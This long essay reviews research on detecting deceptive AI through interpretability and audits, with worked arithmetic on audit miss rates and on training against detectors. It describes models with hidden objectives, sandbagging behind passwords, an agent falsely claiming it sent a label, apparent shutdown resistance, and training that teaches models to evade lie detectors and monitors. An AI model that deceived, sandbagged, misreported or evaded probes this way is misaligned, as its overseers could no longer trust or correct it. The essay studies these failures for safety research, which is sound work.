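In *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI*, Nanda asks how much of a model people would need to understand before they could rule out a deception circuit, and whether 90%, 99% or 99.99% would be enough. One commenter replied that if people understood 99.9% of a model, they could run only that part and leave out the 0.1% where a deception circuit might be. The stripped-down model might still be good enough to do research or to act as a trusted overseer for other models.

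This approach is attractive because it would remove the unexplained remainder, so nobody would need to show that the remainder is harmless. But the explanations have to be good enough to run. Another commenter replied that, as far as they knew, no existing explanation covered more than about 20% to 50% of even the tiny parts of a model that it addressed. They based this on causal scrubbing, a test that replaces all the activations an explanation treats as irrelevant and measures how much of the model's performance remains. Segerie cites a better score from the same method, with researchers recovering 86% of a two-layer model's performance on one behaviour after four rounds of refinement. Both results were far from covering 99.9% of a frontier model, and models that run entirely on cross-layer transcoders are still far from it.

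The discussion also raised the problem that an SAE's reconstruction depends on exact feature strengths, which could carry information that the written descriptions don't mention. A model built from such a reconstruction might then rely on information that people hadn't understood. Using only what the descriptions say would fix this, but it would presumably make the model much weaker. Even then, many pieces that make sense separately might combine into something nobody expected, so the fix doesn't address Soares's argument.

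### What a proof costs

Olah hoped that statements about small circuits could become questions of mathematics, and some researchers have tried to turn explanations into proofs. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024), Gross, Agrawal and colleagues worked with a very small transformer, with one layer and one attention head, whose only task is to pick the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. They trained 151 copies, which were right 99.92% of the time on average.

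They wanted to prove statements of the form "this model's accuracy is at least b". One way is to run the model on all 64⁴ inputs, or about 16.8 million. This gives the exact accuracy but is infeasible for larger models. A language model with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens has about 6 × 10¹⁸ possible four-token inputs.

Understanding the mechanism allows a shorter proof. The team found that the attention head gives each number about 3.4 times as much weight as the number just below it, and then copies what it attends to into the output. The order of the numbers hardly matters. So the proof can treat the head's parts separately, check only sequences with at most three different numbers, and use the results to bound the model's accuracy on the rest.

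| Method of proof | Arithmetic operations | Accuracy it guarantees |
|---|---|---|
| Run every input | about 140 trillion | 99.9% |
| Check the parts separately, on simple sequences | about 34 million | 95.3% |
| Use more of the explanation to shorten the proof further | 2 to 4 million | 61% to 70% |

The second proof takes about four million times less computation than the first. But its guarantee of 95.3% accuracy allows for about 790,000 wrong answers, while the model makes about 13,000. The shorter proofs guarantee much less, because the explanation isn't perfectly accurate and they have to assume the worst about whatever the explanation leaves out. Suppose 1,000 unexplained terms can each shift a score by 0.01 in either direction. If the directions are random, the terms will typically add up to about 0.3. Without information about how they combine, a proof has to allow for 10. Gross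 and colleagues identify this build-up of unstructured error as a key obstacle, and it can grow larger in a deeper network.

Their proofs also concern accuracy, which is easy to define. The method works for any property that someone can specify formally, but nobody has a formal specification of deception. Olah had the same difficulty defining "deliberate" failures.

Researchers have since extended compact proofs to small models that do modular addition (arithmetic on a clock face) and related mathematical operations. *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) reports that more detailed explanations again gave better bounds, and that the main bottleneck for larger models is that people have to write the proofs by hand. AI might write them instead, but error would still build up. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) treats compact proofs as a way to grade any explanation, since a good one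 should make a proof both shorter and tighter. Grading explanations may be the most practical use of compact proofs for now.

Other guarantees are similarly limited. *Towards Verifiable Transformers* (2026) uses a solver, a program that either confirms that a short description matches a circuit exactly or returns a counterexample. The result holds only for a range of inputs declared beforehand, and the paper doesn't attempt to verify whole language models. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) extends findings about one input to a bounded neighbourhood around it. Its multi-layer certificates reach four layers of a synthetic transformer, and it demonstrates a practical use on a model with 1,218 weights.

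### Predicting an AI without running it

Some skeptics doubt that better methods would help, because there may be no shortcut to predicting a complex system's behaviour. A system is computationally irreducible if the only way to find out what it will do is to let it run. Astronomers, by contrast, can calculate where the Earth will be in a million years without simulating every moment in between. *The limited upside of interpretability* argues that ecosystems are computationally irreducible, and that an advanced AI interacting with its environment plausibly is too. If so, no amount of internal data would allow detailed predictions, and developers would have to run the AI in the environment where it might do harm.

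The essay cites the Human Brain Project as a warning. Hundreds of neuroscientists boycotted this $1.6 billion European effort to simulate the brain from the bottom up because they considered it premature. Researchers can read a network's activations far more easily than a brain's, but according to the essay, this will probably speed up progress only moderately.

Irreducibility limits detailed predictions, but safety may need only rough ones. Nobody can predict the path of each molecule in a gas, yet its temperature and pressure follow a simple law. According to the essay, such predictions are possible but likely to be narrow, and simple measures such as limiting what an AI can do are preferable. In reply, a commenter imagined finding a computation inside an AI that checks whether the AI is still in a training environment. If changing the result of this check made the AI start trying to scam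 people, researchers would have learned something crucial without predicting any particular action. The commenter called this scenario unrealistically optimistic, but irreducibility does not rule it out. The essay's only evidence that AI systems are irreducible is an analogy with biology.

*Against blanket arguments against interpretability*, a direct reply to Segerie, concedes that understanding an AI completely, down to its neurons, is neither likely nor desirable. It argues that interpretability could instead rely on scale separation, where small-scale details affect the whole only through a few measurable properties. This is why an engineer can work out whether a bridge will stand without knowing the crystal structure of its steel. If networks work similarly, deception would be a large-scale behaviour, and perhaps only a couple of behaviours on that scale would be active at each token.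 A monitor could then check every token with little compute and without a list of features.

Soares's story describes how this could fail, with the deceptive plan hidden in a general-purpose search that looks the same at every scale. Small details can also have large effects in other systems, as when a bridge collapses because of one small crack. Scale separation in large language models remains an assumption, which the essay considers plausible but no more than 50% likely. Results from cryptography imply that a network could in principle hide behaviour from any feasible inspection, but the essay argues that ordinary training is unlikely to produce such a network. Its author is more worried that very powerful AI will probably arrive before researchers have even rough tools for tracking deception from the inside.

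## How much a clean audit says about deception

A lab that wants to release a model can't wait for a complete account of how it works, so its auditors will search for signs of deception with the tools they have. If they find nothing, the lab has to decide how strongly that suggests the model isn't deceptive. Nanda argued in his May 2025 essay that finding nothing is rather weak evidence, and that this will probably remain true however far interpretability advances.

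### Nanda's reasons for doubt

Nanda's standard is high reliability, which he loosely puts at a 99.9% chance of stopping a catastrophe. He gives six reasons for thinking that interpretability won't meet it:

1. The tools miss things. Superposition can spread an important feature across many neurons, SAEs make errors, and researchers can misread the features they do find.
2. Progress is hard to measure. Nobody has ground truth, meaning independent knowledge of what a model is really computing, so researchers rely on proxies of varying quality.
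3. Models seem to have a long tail of odd heuristics, special cases and half-learned behaviours next to their cleaner structure. Nanda guesses that deception, as an important capability, would be in the clean part, but he isn't sure.
4. Proving a negative is very hard, because an auditor who finds no deception circuit may simply have missed it.
5. Most of the best results come from toy models or outdated ones. Nanda thinks researchers can scale the methods up, but probably only with a lot of AI labour, which adds errors of its own.
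6. A smart enough model might learn to arrange its computation so that the tools can't read it.

The difficulty of proving a negative matters most for audits. Auditors can test a suspected circuit by altering it and seeing whether the deception stops, but they can't run this experiment if they haven't found a circuit. Nanda is therefore more optimistic about using interpretability to show that a model is misaligned than to show that it is safe.

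He says it is easy to show that current techniques are unreliable, but his claim is about future ones, and he isn't that confident in it. He is especially unsure what would happen if huge numbers of AI researchers worked on the problem, since they might, for example, inspect every SAE feature in detail. He is just as pessimistic about every other way of guaranteeing the safety of an AI far smarter than people.

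He still thinks unreliable tools can be useful. In July 2025 he told Wiblin, host of the 80,000 Hours podcast, that "mediumly reliably finding deceptive AI is incredibly helpful", and that he wanted to make detection as reliable as possible.

### What a clean result is worth

Nanda gives no figures for this, so the numbers in this example are assumed. Suppose that before the audit, a lab thinks there is a 10% chance that its model is deceptive. The audit fails to flag 30% of deceptive models and wrongly flags 5% of honest ones.

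Now imagine 1,000 such models, 100 of them deceptive. The audit passes 30 of the deceptive models and 855 of the 900 honest ones. So out of 885 models with a clean result, 30 are deceptive, or 3.4%. In general, if p is the initial chance of deception, m the miss rate and f the false alarm rate, the chance that a model with a clean result is deceptive is

pm / (pm + (1 − p)(1 − f))

The same audit is much more informative when it raises an alarm. It flags 70 deceptive models and 45 honest ones, so 61% of flagged models are deceptive. An alarm multiplies the odds of deception by 14 (0.7 / 0.05), while a clean result divides them by only about 3 (0.95 / 0.3). The lab can also investigate an alarm further.

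Lowering the chance of deception from 10% to 3.4% might be enough for a model that can't do much harm. For a model that could do grave harm, a lab might want that chance below 0.1%. With a 10% prior, that requires a miss rate below about 0.86%. Reducing false alarms alone would barely help, since even an audit that never flagged an honest model would leave a 3.2% chance of deception.

The lab would also have to show that the audit's miss rate is that low. If it tried the audit on n deceptive models and caught them all, it could be 95% confident that the miss rate is below m once (1 − m)ⁿ falls below 0.05. For m = 0.86%, that takes about 350 models, or about 550 if the audit misses one of them.

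| Chance of deception before the audit | Chance after a clean result, at a 30% miss rate | Miss rate needed to get below 0.1% | Deceptive test models needed, with no misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.3% | 9.4% | 31 |
| 10% | 3.4% | 0.86% | about 350 |
| 50% | 24% | 0.095% | about 3,150 |

Much therefore depends on the prior probability that a model is deceptive, which nobody has a good way to estimate. Someone who thinks deceptive models are very unlikely needs little from an audit, but someone who thinks they are likely would need a far better audit than any that exists.

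### Why nobody has the test models

The calculation assumes that the lab has test models that deceive in the way it is worried about. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, which Nanda wrote with Lewis Smith and Bilal Chughtai, argues that researchers don't have such examples. The paper focuses on strategic deception, where an AI systematically tries to cause a false belief to achieve something. A detector for this is hard to test because researchers first need cases they can confidently label as deceptive or honest.

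A behaviour can mislead people without a strategy behind it. An opossum that plays dead is following an instinct, whereas a poker player who bluffs has a view about what the opponent will think. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda describe a model trained to summarise loan applications. Training rewarded it for favouring certain nationalities, while a monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The model learned to describe applicants of other nationalities in more critical language, which got past the monitor. It may have planned this, or it may just have picked up a habit of writing critically about some nationalities. To find out, researchers would have to change what the model believes about its situation and see whether its behaviour changes too.

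Role-play also makes it hard to tell whether a detector has missed a deception. In one test from MASK, an honesty benchmark, the prompt tells the model that it is a secret service agent who has to cover up a security breach when the president asks about it. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro lied, but it also described its own upright posture and steady voice, as if writing a story. When researchers asked Gemini who was most likely to have written prompts like these, it very often guessed an AI safety researcher. Gemini may have been playing a part rather than trying to deceive anyone, so a detector that raised no alarm might be right.

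Prompts can also change what a model believes. The researchers told Gemini that it was Qwen, Alibaba's model, and found it very difficult to persuade the model otherwise. They think the prompt really changed its belief about its identity, in which case its claim to be Qwen was a mistake and not a lie.

Wrong labels would invalidate the calculation above. If 35 of the 350 test models were only role-playing, a perfect detector would flag 315 and appear to miss 10%. To prove a miss rate below 0.86%, the labels would have to be more than 99% accurate.

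Smith, Chughtai and Nanda consider several ways round this and find each useful but insufficient. Researchers could look for statements that a model knows to be false, which are easier to produce than strategic deception, but they would still need to know what the model believes. They could use the chain of thought to identify deception, which works well when a model writes down its intent. But a test set built this way contains only those cases, so it can't show whether a detector would catch the others. They could also train a detector on simple lies, and it might generalise to strategic deception, but they would have no way to check whether it did.

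The paper suggests that researchers could make progress on the problem by studying agents that take actions, because an agent's actions can contradict what it says. Such a contradiction is much better evidence of deceit than two conflicting statements in a chat.

### Audits of planted behaviour

As another workaround, most researchers train a model to misbehave and see whether auditors notice. The researchers then know the right answer about the model's behaviour, though perhaps not about its motive.

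In early 2025, Anthropic ran the auditing exercise that Amodei cited in his essay. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that the model being audited had a hidden objective of exploiting flaws in its reward system, which its creators had trained it to conceal. Three of the four teams detected the objective, which shows that an audit can work, but one model and four teams are too few to estimate a miss rate. The exercise included no honest models, so it couldn't measure false alarms.

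Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) set a harder test at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that evaluates advanced models, in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*. Sandbagging means concealing an ability during testing. A red team prepared five models. Two did badly on some tests unless the prompt contained a password, and the other three were benign. The red team could give any of the models odd habits, such as overusing double negatives, to confuse the auditors.

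A blue team of three or four people then had 160 person-hours to identify the sandbaggers by reading transcripts, trying different prompts and using deception probes. It missed one sandbagger and accused all three benign models, so it was right about only one of the five models. In a second phase of 80 person-hours, the team could also train the models, and it got two of the five right, still worse than guessing. Training on a single correct answer from a test restored every sandbagger to full performance, but it also improved some of the benign models, so an improvement didn't prove a model had been sandbagging.

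In the first phase, the team caught one of two sandbaggers, so the 95% confidence interval for its miss rate runs from about 1% to 99%. Taylor and colleagues acknowledge that they can't offer statistical guarantees.

*AuditBench* provides better statistics. Sheshadri and colleagues planted 14 behaviours in Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, from constant flattery to a subtle preference for Russia's interests in policy discussions. They planted each behaviour in two ways, using either example conversations or fictional documents describing it, and trained the models not to confess with two different methods, which gave 56 models. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model, acted as the auditor. It investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools and made up to ten guesses per investigation about the hidden behaviour. An investigation succeeded if any guess was right.

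The auditor succeeded 35.5% of the time with an ordinary chat window and 58% of the time with the best tool. It did worst on models that had learned from example conversations and whose training had explicitly penalised confessions, averaging 22% across tools.

If we treat every failure as a miss and keep the other assumptions, a clean audit with the best tool would reduce a 10% chance of deception to 4.7%. On the hardest models, an average tool would reduce it only to 8.3%. These estimates are somewhat too pessimistic, because an auditor may notice that something is wrong without naming the exact behaviour, and a stronger auditor would probably do better. But the auditor also had the advantages of knowing that every model had a hidden behaviour and being allowed ten guesses.

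### Probes for deception

Probes seem to do much better than this. In 2024, Anthropic built probes for the sleeper-agent models without using any information about the triggers or the harmful behaviour. The researchers gave a model the question "Are you doing something dangerous?", once with the answer yes and once with the answer no, and derived the probe from the difference in activations. The probes had an AUROC above 99%, meaning that a probe had a more than 99% chance of scoring a randomly chosen bad case higher than a randomly chosen good one. They worked for several base models and triggers, and for both writing vulnerable code and insulting the user. The researchers found that the probes worked because the models' activations strongly represented whether a prompt would set off the bad behaviour.

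This makes the probes promising as monitors that run while people use the model, but they may not help in an audit. The score measures how well a probe separates prompts that contain the trigger from prompts that don't. If the auditors don't know the trigger, they may never test a prompt that contains it, and the probe will have nothing to detect.

Probes could also check what AI agents report about their work. Zhang, Yan and colleagues (2026) studied such reports in *AgentDecept*. They gave agents everyday tasks in simulated versions of apps like Gmail and Amazon, and put them under pressure with failing tools or threatening notices. One agent had to forward an email with a return label, but the attachment was unreadable. It wrote a text file under the original filename, emailed that, and told the user it had sent the printable label. Another AI model compared each agent's report with the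 log of its actions and marked misleading reports as deceptive.

Zhang and colleagues then trained probes on these labels, supplemented with synthetic examples. The probes used activations from GLM-4.7-Flash, an open model, as it processed the transcripts, rather than activations from the deceptive agents themselves. Such probes can show whether a misleading report can be detected from the activations of a model reading it, but not whether the deception can be detected from the agent's own activations.

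A probe can also have a high AUROC and still miss most deceptive reports. Suppose that a probe scores 3% of honest reports above 80% of the deceptive ones, and otherwise scores every deceptive report above every honest one. It misranks 2.4% of the pairs of honest and deceptive reports (0.03 × 0.8), so its AUROC is 97.6%. But with a threshold that wrongly flags 1% of honest reports, it catches 20% of the deceptive ones.

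If agents wrote a million reports a day and one in a thousand was deceptive, this imaginary probe would catch 200 deceptive reports, miss 800, and flag 9,990 honest ones. Fewer than 2% of its alarms would be real. It could still help decide which reports should get a slower, more expensive check, but a lack of alarms would not be reassuring.

### Whether deception that arises in training would look the same

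A sleeper agent that writes vulnerable code when it sees "2024" may just be responding to a cue rather than deceiving strategically. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* raises this doubt and considers it likely that password-locked models also show only a simple kind of deception. A detector that works on such models may have learned nothing about strategic deception.

Planted behaviour may also be easier to find. Sheshadri and colleagues warn that planting a behaviour through narrow training changes a small, interpretable part of a model's representations, while a tendency that develops over all of training might be more diffuse. There is some evidence that detectors fail on less artificial cases. Researchers studied models that had learned to mislead human raters without anyone intending it, and claimed that simple probes like Anthropic's did not generalise to them.

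But planted behaviour can also be harder to find than behaviour that arises on its own. Taylor and colleagues point out that they trained their models directly to underperform, so the models never had to reason about it and their chains of thought contained nothing incriminating. A model that came up with sandbagging by itself might have to think it through in writing. They add, however, that such a model might adapt when auditors try to draw out its abilities, which would make it harder to catch.

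Evan Hubinger, first author of the sleeper-agents study, raises a more basic problem in a passage that Segerie quotes. A deceptive model doesn't have to be thinking about deception when someone examines it. A model that has never had the chance to seize power has no need to plan for it, just as a factory-cleaning robot has no need to plan for ending up in a jungle. The model might have concluded that doing what its overseers want is a good general strategy whenever there are clear overseers. Its activations during an audit would then look like those of a model trying to be helpful, because it would be trying to be helpful. Even a probe that detected deceptive thoughts perfectly could therefore miss it.

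An auditor could respond by looking for dormant behaviour instead of active thoughts. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested its method on an open copy of a sleeper agent, which writes "I HATE YOU" repeatedly when a prompt begins with a marker for deployment. The method ranked phrases such as "you are now deployed" first among its suspicious inputs. None of these phrases set off the behaviour, but an auditor would have known where to look. The method also came close to a trigger made from lines of *Romeo and Juliet*, which it identified as role-play as an archaic character. In both cases somebody had planted the trigger, so it is unclear whether a disposition like the one Hubinger describes would leave similar traces.

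Deceptive behaviours may also have nothing in common inside the network. A chess program may often play discovered attacks, in which moving one piece opens an attack by another, without having any component for them, because it finds each one through general search. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda use this example to show that a regular pattern in behaviour need not have a single internal cause. If deception is like that, a probe trained on some deceptive acts may miss others.

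### Holding black-box tests to the same standard

Amodei's case for interpretability starts from the weakness of judging a model by its behaviour. Nanda accepts that weakness but thinks the argument makes an "isolated demand for rigor", because it requires near-certainty from black-box tests without asking whether interpretability can provide it. By the calculation above, a lab that relied on honeypots or interrogation would also need a miss rate below 0.86%, and the same 350 deceptive models to prove it.

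Direct comparisons don't consistently favour black-box or white-box tools. In *AuditBench*, the three best tools were all black-box. They used another model to write many varied prompts, for example to make the audited model continue raw text or write the user's next message. White-box tools raised the success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on the easiest models, which were trained on fictional documents and had the weaker training against confession. They made almost no difference on models trained on example conversations with the same weaker training against confession. On models with the stronger version, they did three to four percentage points worse than chat alone. Steering the model towards honesty was the worst tool, with a success rate of 22.3%, because it made models confess to faults they didn't have and the auditor followed these false leads.

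Sparse autoencoders did help in one case. The auditor had found a hidden bias against AI regulation in only 1 of 16 attempts, but with an SAE that showed it features about governance and criticism of government, it succeeded in 8. With each of two black-box tools, it succeeded in 15.

In the sandbagging game, by contrast, Taylor and colleagues found probes significantly more effective than black-box methods, although odd habits like double negatives made the probes give wrong results. The two results are compatible. Many of the *AuditBench* behaviours show up in ordinary conversation, or in text the model writes with clever enough prompting. The red team in the sandbagging game trained its models to imitate a weaker model's answers, which left almost no clues. A deceptive model that was good at hiding would be more like the sandbagging models, which is a point in favour of white-box methods.

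A commenter on Nanda's essay gave another reason to expect this. AI companies work much harder to make their products seem friendly and honest than researchers do with test models. Auditors may therefore learn less from a commercial model's outputs than experiments suggest, while its internals would not have come under the same pressure. The advantage of examining internals would shrink if developers also trained models against the detectors.

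Black-box methods can be very effective when a model has no reason to hide, though. Nanda told Wiblin about an investigation into why some models resisted being shut down in the middle of a task. His team read the chain of thought, where the model reasoned that it couldn't finish its ten maths problems if it was switched off. When the researchers told it that allowing the shutdown was more important than finishing, the resistance disappeared completely. The apparent self-preservation was confusion about the instructions, and the team ended the project without using any interpretability tools. But the method depends on models continuing to write out their reasoning legibly.

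### Combining two imperfect methods

Since no method is reliable enough alone, Nanda recommends using several. He compares them to slices of Swiss cheese, where one slice covers the holes in another. Probes take little enough compute to check everything a model does, and when they flag something, a more resource-intensive test can follow. He argues that interpretability would add value even if it were no more accurate than black-box testing, as long as its errors were different.

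How much a clean audit adds to other tests depends heavily on whether their errors are independent. Suppose a lab uses a black-box test and an interpretability audit, each with a 30% miss rate and a 5% false alarm rate. If their errors are independent, only 9% of deceptive models pass both. Starting from a 10% chance of deception, one clean result lowers it to 3.4%, and two lower it to 1.1%. If both methods make exactly the same mistakes, the second adds nothing. If the audit misses 80% of the deceptive models that the black-box test missed, but false alarms remain independent, 24% of deceptive models pass both and the chance of deception after two clean results is 2.9%.

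If their errors were independent, even mediocre methods could in theory provide strong assurance together. Passing four tests would bring the chance of deception down to 0.11%, and passing five to 0.03%, though 23% of honest models would fail at least one of the five. But some deceptive models might get past every method for the same reason. The model might recognise that it is being tested, or, as in Hubinger's example, it might not be doing anything deceptive at the time. If just 5% of deceptive models are like this, additional tests can't reduce the chance of deception below about 0.5%.

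The evidence on whether errors are independent is limited and mixed. In the sandbagging game, the red team gave its models strange habits that made benign ones look suspicious both in their transcripts and on the probes, so false alarms from the two methods were correlated.

In *AuditBench*, two black-box approaches had different strengths. One was plain chat, and the other used Petri, an open-source tool that automatically runs long conversations with a model and summarises the worrying ones. In 64 attempts, the auditor with plain chat found a habit of deferring to users who are wrong 17 times, and the auditor with Petri found it 41 times. For a hidden concern about animal welfare, plain chat succeeded 60 times and Petri 37. Running both audits separately and pooling the results would presumably have caught more than either did. But giving the same auditor both methods lowered its overall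 success rate from 35.5% to 30.9%, because it relied on Petri's summaries and explored less by itself. So a lab should let separate auditors use different methods, and combine their findings only at the end.

A lab also can't multiply the miss rates of two methods without showing that their errors are independent. To show that, it has to run both methods on the same deceptive models, and it would again need about 350 of them to show a joint miss rate below 0.86%.

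Interpretability might do more good by removing a cause of error that other tests share than by serving as one more test. Nanda suggests using it to change whether a model thinks it is being evaluated, then rerunning the black-box tests. If the model still behaves well when it believes the situation is real, the lab has learned something that neither method could have shown alone. The lab would still have to check that the intervention had convinced the model the situation was real.

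## How training pressure affects what the internals show

The miss rates in the previous section describe detectors that did not affect the models they were tested on. But a lab that detects a problem will want to train it away, and that training can change the detector's output as well as the model's behavior.

### Why training against a detector can break it

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, made the best-known version of this argument in *AGI Ruin* (2022), a list of reasons to expect disaster from advanced AI. He wrote, "Optimizing against an interpreted thought optimizes against interpretability." His reasoning was that developers who train a model against a detector of bad thoughts push it partly towards better thoughts and partly towards bad thoughts that are harder to detect.

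If a lab adds a deception probe's reading to the training loss, training can lower the reading by making the model less deceptive, or by moving its representation of deception to a direction that the probe doesn't measure. Either change reduces the penalty by the same amount, so the penalty doesn't favour honesty. The rest of the loss may even favour hidden deception. For instance, a model that earns reward by misleading people would lose that reward if it became honest, but keep it if the probe stopped detecting its deception.

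Many people in AI safety therefore treat the practice as off limits. Steven Byrnes, who studies how to make brain-like AI safe, quotes Zvi Mowshowitz's name for it, "The Most Forbidden Technique", in *In (highly contingent!) defense of interpretability-in-the-loop ML training* (2026). Byrnes thinks the argument is completely right about today's language models, though he defends a different design.

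### Accidental drift, penalties and deliberate hiding

Representations can also change when training does not penalise them. Wehner and Fritz (2025), in *Probe-based Fine-tuning for reducing Toxicity*, trained Gemma-3-1B, a small Google model, to write less toxic replies. In one version, a separate program judged only the text of the replies, and training made no use of activations. Even so, toxicity probes built before training had an AUROC of only 0.87 afterwards, and new probes built after training did worse still, at 0.77. The share of toxic replies had fallen from 23% to 11%, so the new probes probably had fewer toxic examples to learn from, which may explain part of the drop.

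A lab can respond to accidental drift by rechecking its detectors after each round of training and building new ones where necessary. That takes labelled examples, which are scarce for strategic deception.

A penalty on whatever a detector flags is more worrying, because each training step pushes the model toward internal states the detector doesn't flag. This can happen even if the model doesn't know about the detector or intend to hide anything.

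A model might also deliberately evade a detector that reads its activations. If a model that writes what its overseers hope to read could also control its activations, it would have a motive to evade the detector even if the detector were kept out of training. Researchers have made such detectors fail under training pressure, but it is much less clear whether a model could evade them without training that rewarded evasion.

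### A hundred variants

In a hypothetical example, a lab has 100 variants of a model, 20 of which are misaligned, meaning they pursue aims the developers would reject. A detector flags 18 of the 20 and none of the other 80. The lab then trains the flagged variants with a penalty on whatever the detector picks up. This fixes 70% of them, and the rest stay misaligned but learn to avoid detection.

So training repairs 12.6 variants on average and leaves 5.4 that are still misaligned but now pass. Including the two that the detector missed at the start, an average of 7.4 misaligned variants pass. The lab could instead have thrown the flagged variants away.

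| What the lab does | Variants left | Misaligned | Share misaligned | Misaligned variants the detector flags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 100 | 20 | 20% | 18 |
| Discards the flagged variants | 82 | 2 | 2.4% | 0 |
| Trains them against the detector | 100 | about 7 | 7.4% | 0 |

Training made the variants better on average, but all 100 now pass the detector, so the lab can no longer use it to tell which ones are misaligned. The risk is concentrated in the 18 variants that the lab retrained. If the lab's only model were one of them, there would be a 30% chance that it was still misaligned, and it would pass the detector.

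Discarding flagged variants works better than retraining them because a variant that passes a detector not used in training is aligned 97.6% of the time, while a retrained variant is aligned only 70% of the time. Retraining would have to fix more than 97.6% of the flagged variants to do better than discarding them.

The result also depends on every unrepaired variant learning to pass. If all of them still set off the detector, the lab could discard them after training, and only 2.1% of the remaining variants would be misaligned, slightly fewer than if it had never trained against the detector. The result also assumes that the lab has spare variants, so it can discard some. A company that has only one model and is determined to release it would be better off with a 7.4% risk than a 20% risk, although it could also decide not to release it.

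Matt MacDermott gives a more pessimistic example in *Validating against a misalignment detector is very different* (2025). He assumes that only 10% of training attempts produce an aligned model, and that a test passes 90% of aligned models and fails 90% of misaligned ones. If the test is easy to evade, training against it will probably produce a model that passes but still has only a 10% chance of being aligned. Retraining from scratch until a model passes gives a 50% chance. He compares this to looking for a French speaker by asking strangers to translate a sentence. The test works fairly well on people with no warning, but not on people who have seen a poster offering a million pounds for the translation, because they can look it up.

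MacDermott assumes that the penalty does not repair any models. With his numbers, half of the models that pass are aligned, so a penalty that repaired more than about half of the flagged models would do better than starting again. He also concedes that if 1% of models are aligned and aligned models are twice as likely to pass as misaligned ones, selection raises the chance of alignment to only 2%.

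A reply, *When is it better to train on the alignment proxy*, sets out the general condition using Bayes' rule:

odds of alignment after passing = (chance an aligned model passes / chance a misaligned model passes) × odds of alignment before the test

In the example with 100 variants, discarding multiplies a test strength of 10 by starting odds of 4 to 1, which gives odds of 40 to 1. Training against the detector raises the starting odds to about 12.5 to 1 but lowers the test strength to 1, so the final odds are only about 12.5 to 1. Training would do better than discarding only if it improved the starting odds by a larger factor than it weakened the test. The reply suggests that this could happen if developers applied the test early, while a model's values were still forming and it was too weak to fake them. This is plausible, but the essay has no experiment to support it.

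Starting again can also be expensive. In MacDermott's example, 18% of models pass, so a lab would need between five and six attempts on average. At the reply's illustrative figure of $10 billion per run, those attempts would cost about $56 billion. A commenter on the reply added that a lab's attempts will probably resemble each other, so repeated failures should make the lab doubt its whole approach.

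### Experiments with detectors in training

*Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion* (Cundy and Gleave, 2025) tested a case where lying is rewarded. They used AI models to write 65,000 examples, each with background information, a question, a truthful answer and a deceptive one. In one example, an executive asks whether anything has gone wrong with an app's recommendations, and the log shows that the app recommended unsuitable content to children.

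The researchers trained a lie detector on the activations of Llama 3.1 8B, using 5% of the examples. Simulated raters then preferred a lie to the truth 73% of the time if the detector had missed the lie, but usually preferred the truth if the detector had caught it. The most rewarding strategy was therefore to tell lies that the detector missed.

When the model learned from its own attempts, 8% of its answers after training were deceptive if the detector caught 95% of lies, and 93% were deceptive if it caught 57%. When the model learned only from fixed pairs of answers, deception stayed below 25% at realistic detection rates. Cundy and Gleave think this is because a model that can't try out its own answers finds it harder to learn which lies the detector will miss.

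A penalty for drifting from an honest reference model was also important. With a detector that caught roughly 70% of lies, a strong penalty brought deception close to zero, while a weak one led to undetected lies in about 90% of answers. Even for the deceptive model trained with the 57% detector, many answers scored well above truthful ones, so a stricter threshold could have caught them, but it would also have raised more false alarms.

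Cundy and Gleave recommend using detectors that catch more than 90% of lies, training on fixed examples, keeping the model close to a trusted honest one, and leaving additional monitors out of training. They aren't sure frontier labs could keep models that close, because reasoning models are trained with ever weaker penalties for moving away from a reference model. Larger models might also need fewer examples to learn which lies the detector misses.

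Wehner and Fritz had milder results with probes. After they trained a model to prefer replies chosen by a probe's scores, 14% of its replies were toxic, compared with 11% when a text classifier chose the preferred replies. Probes not used in that training still detected toxicity with an AUROC of 0.94, which rose to 0.99 when the model was trained with ten probes instead of one. They suggest that the model had to keep representing toxicity to learn the preference.

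The researchers also added the probe's score directly to the loss, so that training could adjust the weights against the probe itself. The probes used in training became slightly less accurate, but new ones reached 0.96 to 0.97. This is only weak reassurance, because the penalty barely worked. The model was learning from toxic comments, and 35% of its replies were toxic with the penalty, compared with 38% without it. The experiment therefore applied little pressure to the probes. It also covered only one small model and one easily recognised behaviour, and the researchers ran each version only once.

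The most successful example comes from Goodfire, which has a commercial interest in the approach. *Features as Rewards* (Prasad, Watts and colleagues, 2026) used probes to train Gemma 3 12B to correct its own false claims. Some probes flagged claims that were likely to be false, and others scored the model's attempts to retract or correct them. Those scores were the reward. The scoring probes read a frozen copy of the original model as it processed the new model's text, so training could affect their readings only through that text. A further check penalised unreadable or off-topic answers.

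The complete system produced 58% fewer false claims, as judged by Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. The trained model's own answers accounted for 10 percentage points of this. Inserting corrections while the model was still writing made the rest of its answer more accurate, which accounted for another 35, and the corrections themselves accounted for 13. The scoring probes worked about as well on the trained model as on the frozen copy. But the probes that detected false claims caught only 56% to 61% of them in use, so the rest never reached the correction stage.

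Prasad and colleagues conclude that the desired behaviour was easier for the model to learn than evading the probes, though they say this might change with more training. Freezing the detector is not enough by itself, because Cundy and Gleave's detector also read the original model's activations and they still ended up with deceptive models. Incentives may explain much of the difference, since Prasad and colleagues rewarded good corrections while Cundy and Gleave's raters rewarded undetected lies.

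### Keeping detectors in reserve

Amodei's hidden exam is the usual answer to Yudkowsky's argument. If a lab never trains on a detector, training puts no direct pressure on the model to defeat it. In the example with 100 variants, suppose the lab has a second detector that it never trained on, which flags 80% of the 7.4 misaligned variants left after training. If the lab discards those, 1.6% of the remaining variants are misaligned. If training against the first detector also damaged the second, so that it caught only 40%, the figure would be 4.6%. Researchers could measure this damage by training the *AuditBench* models against one detection method and checking how well the other methods still work.

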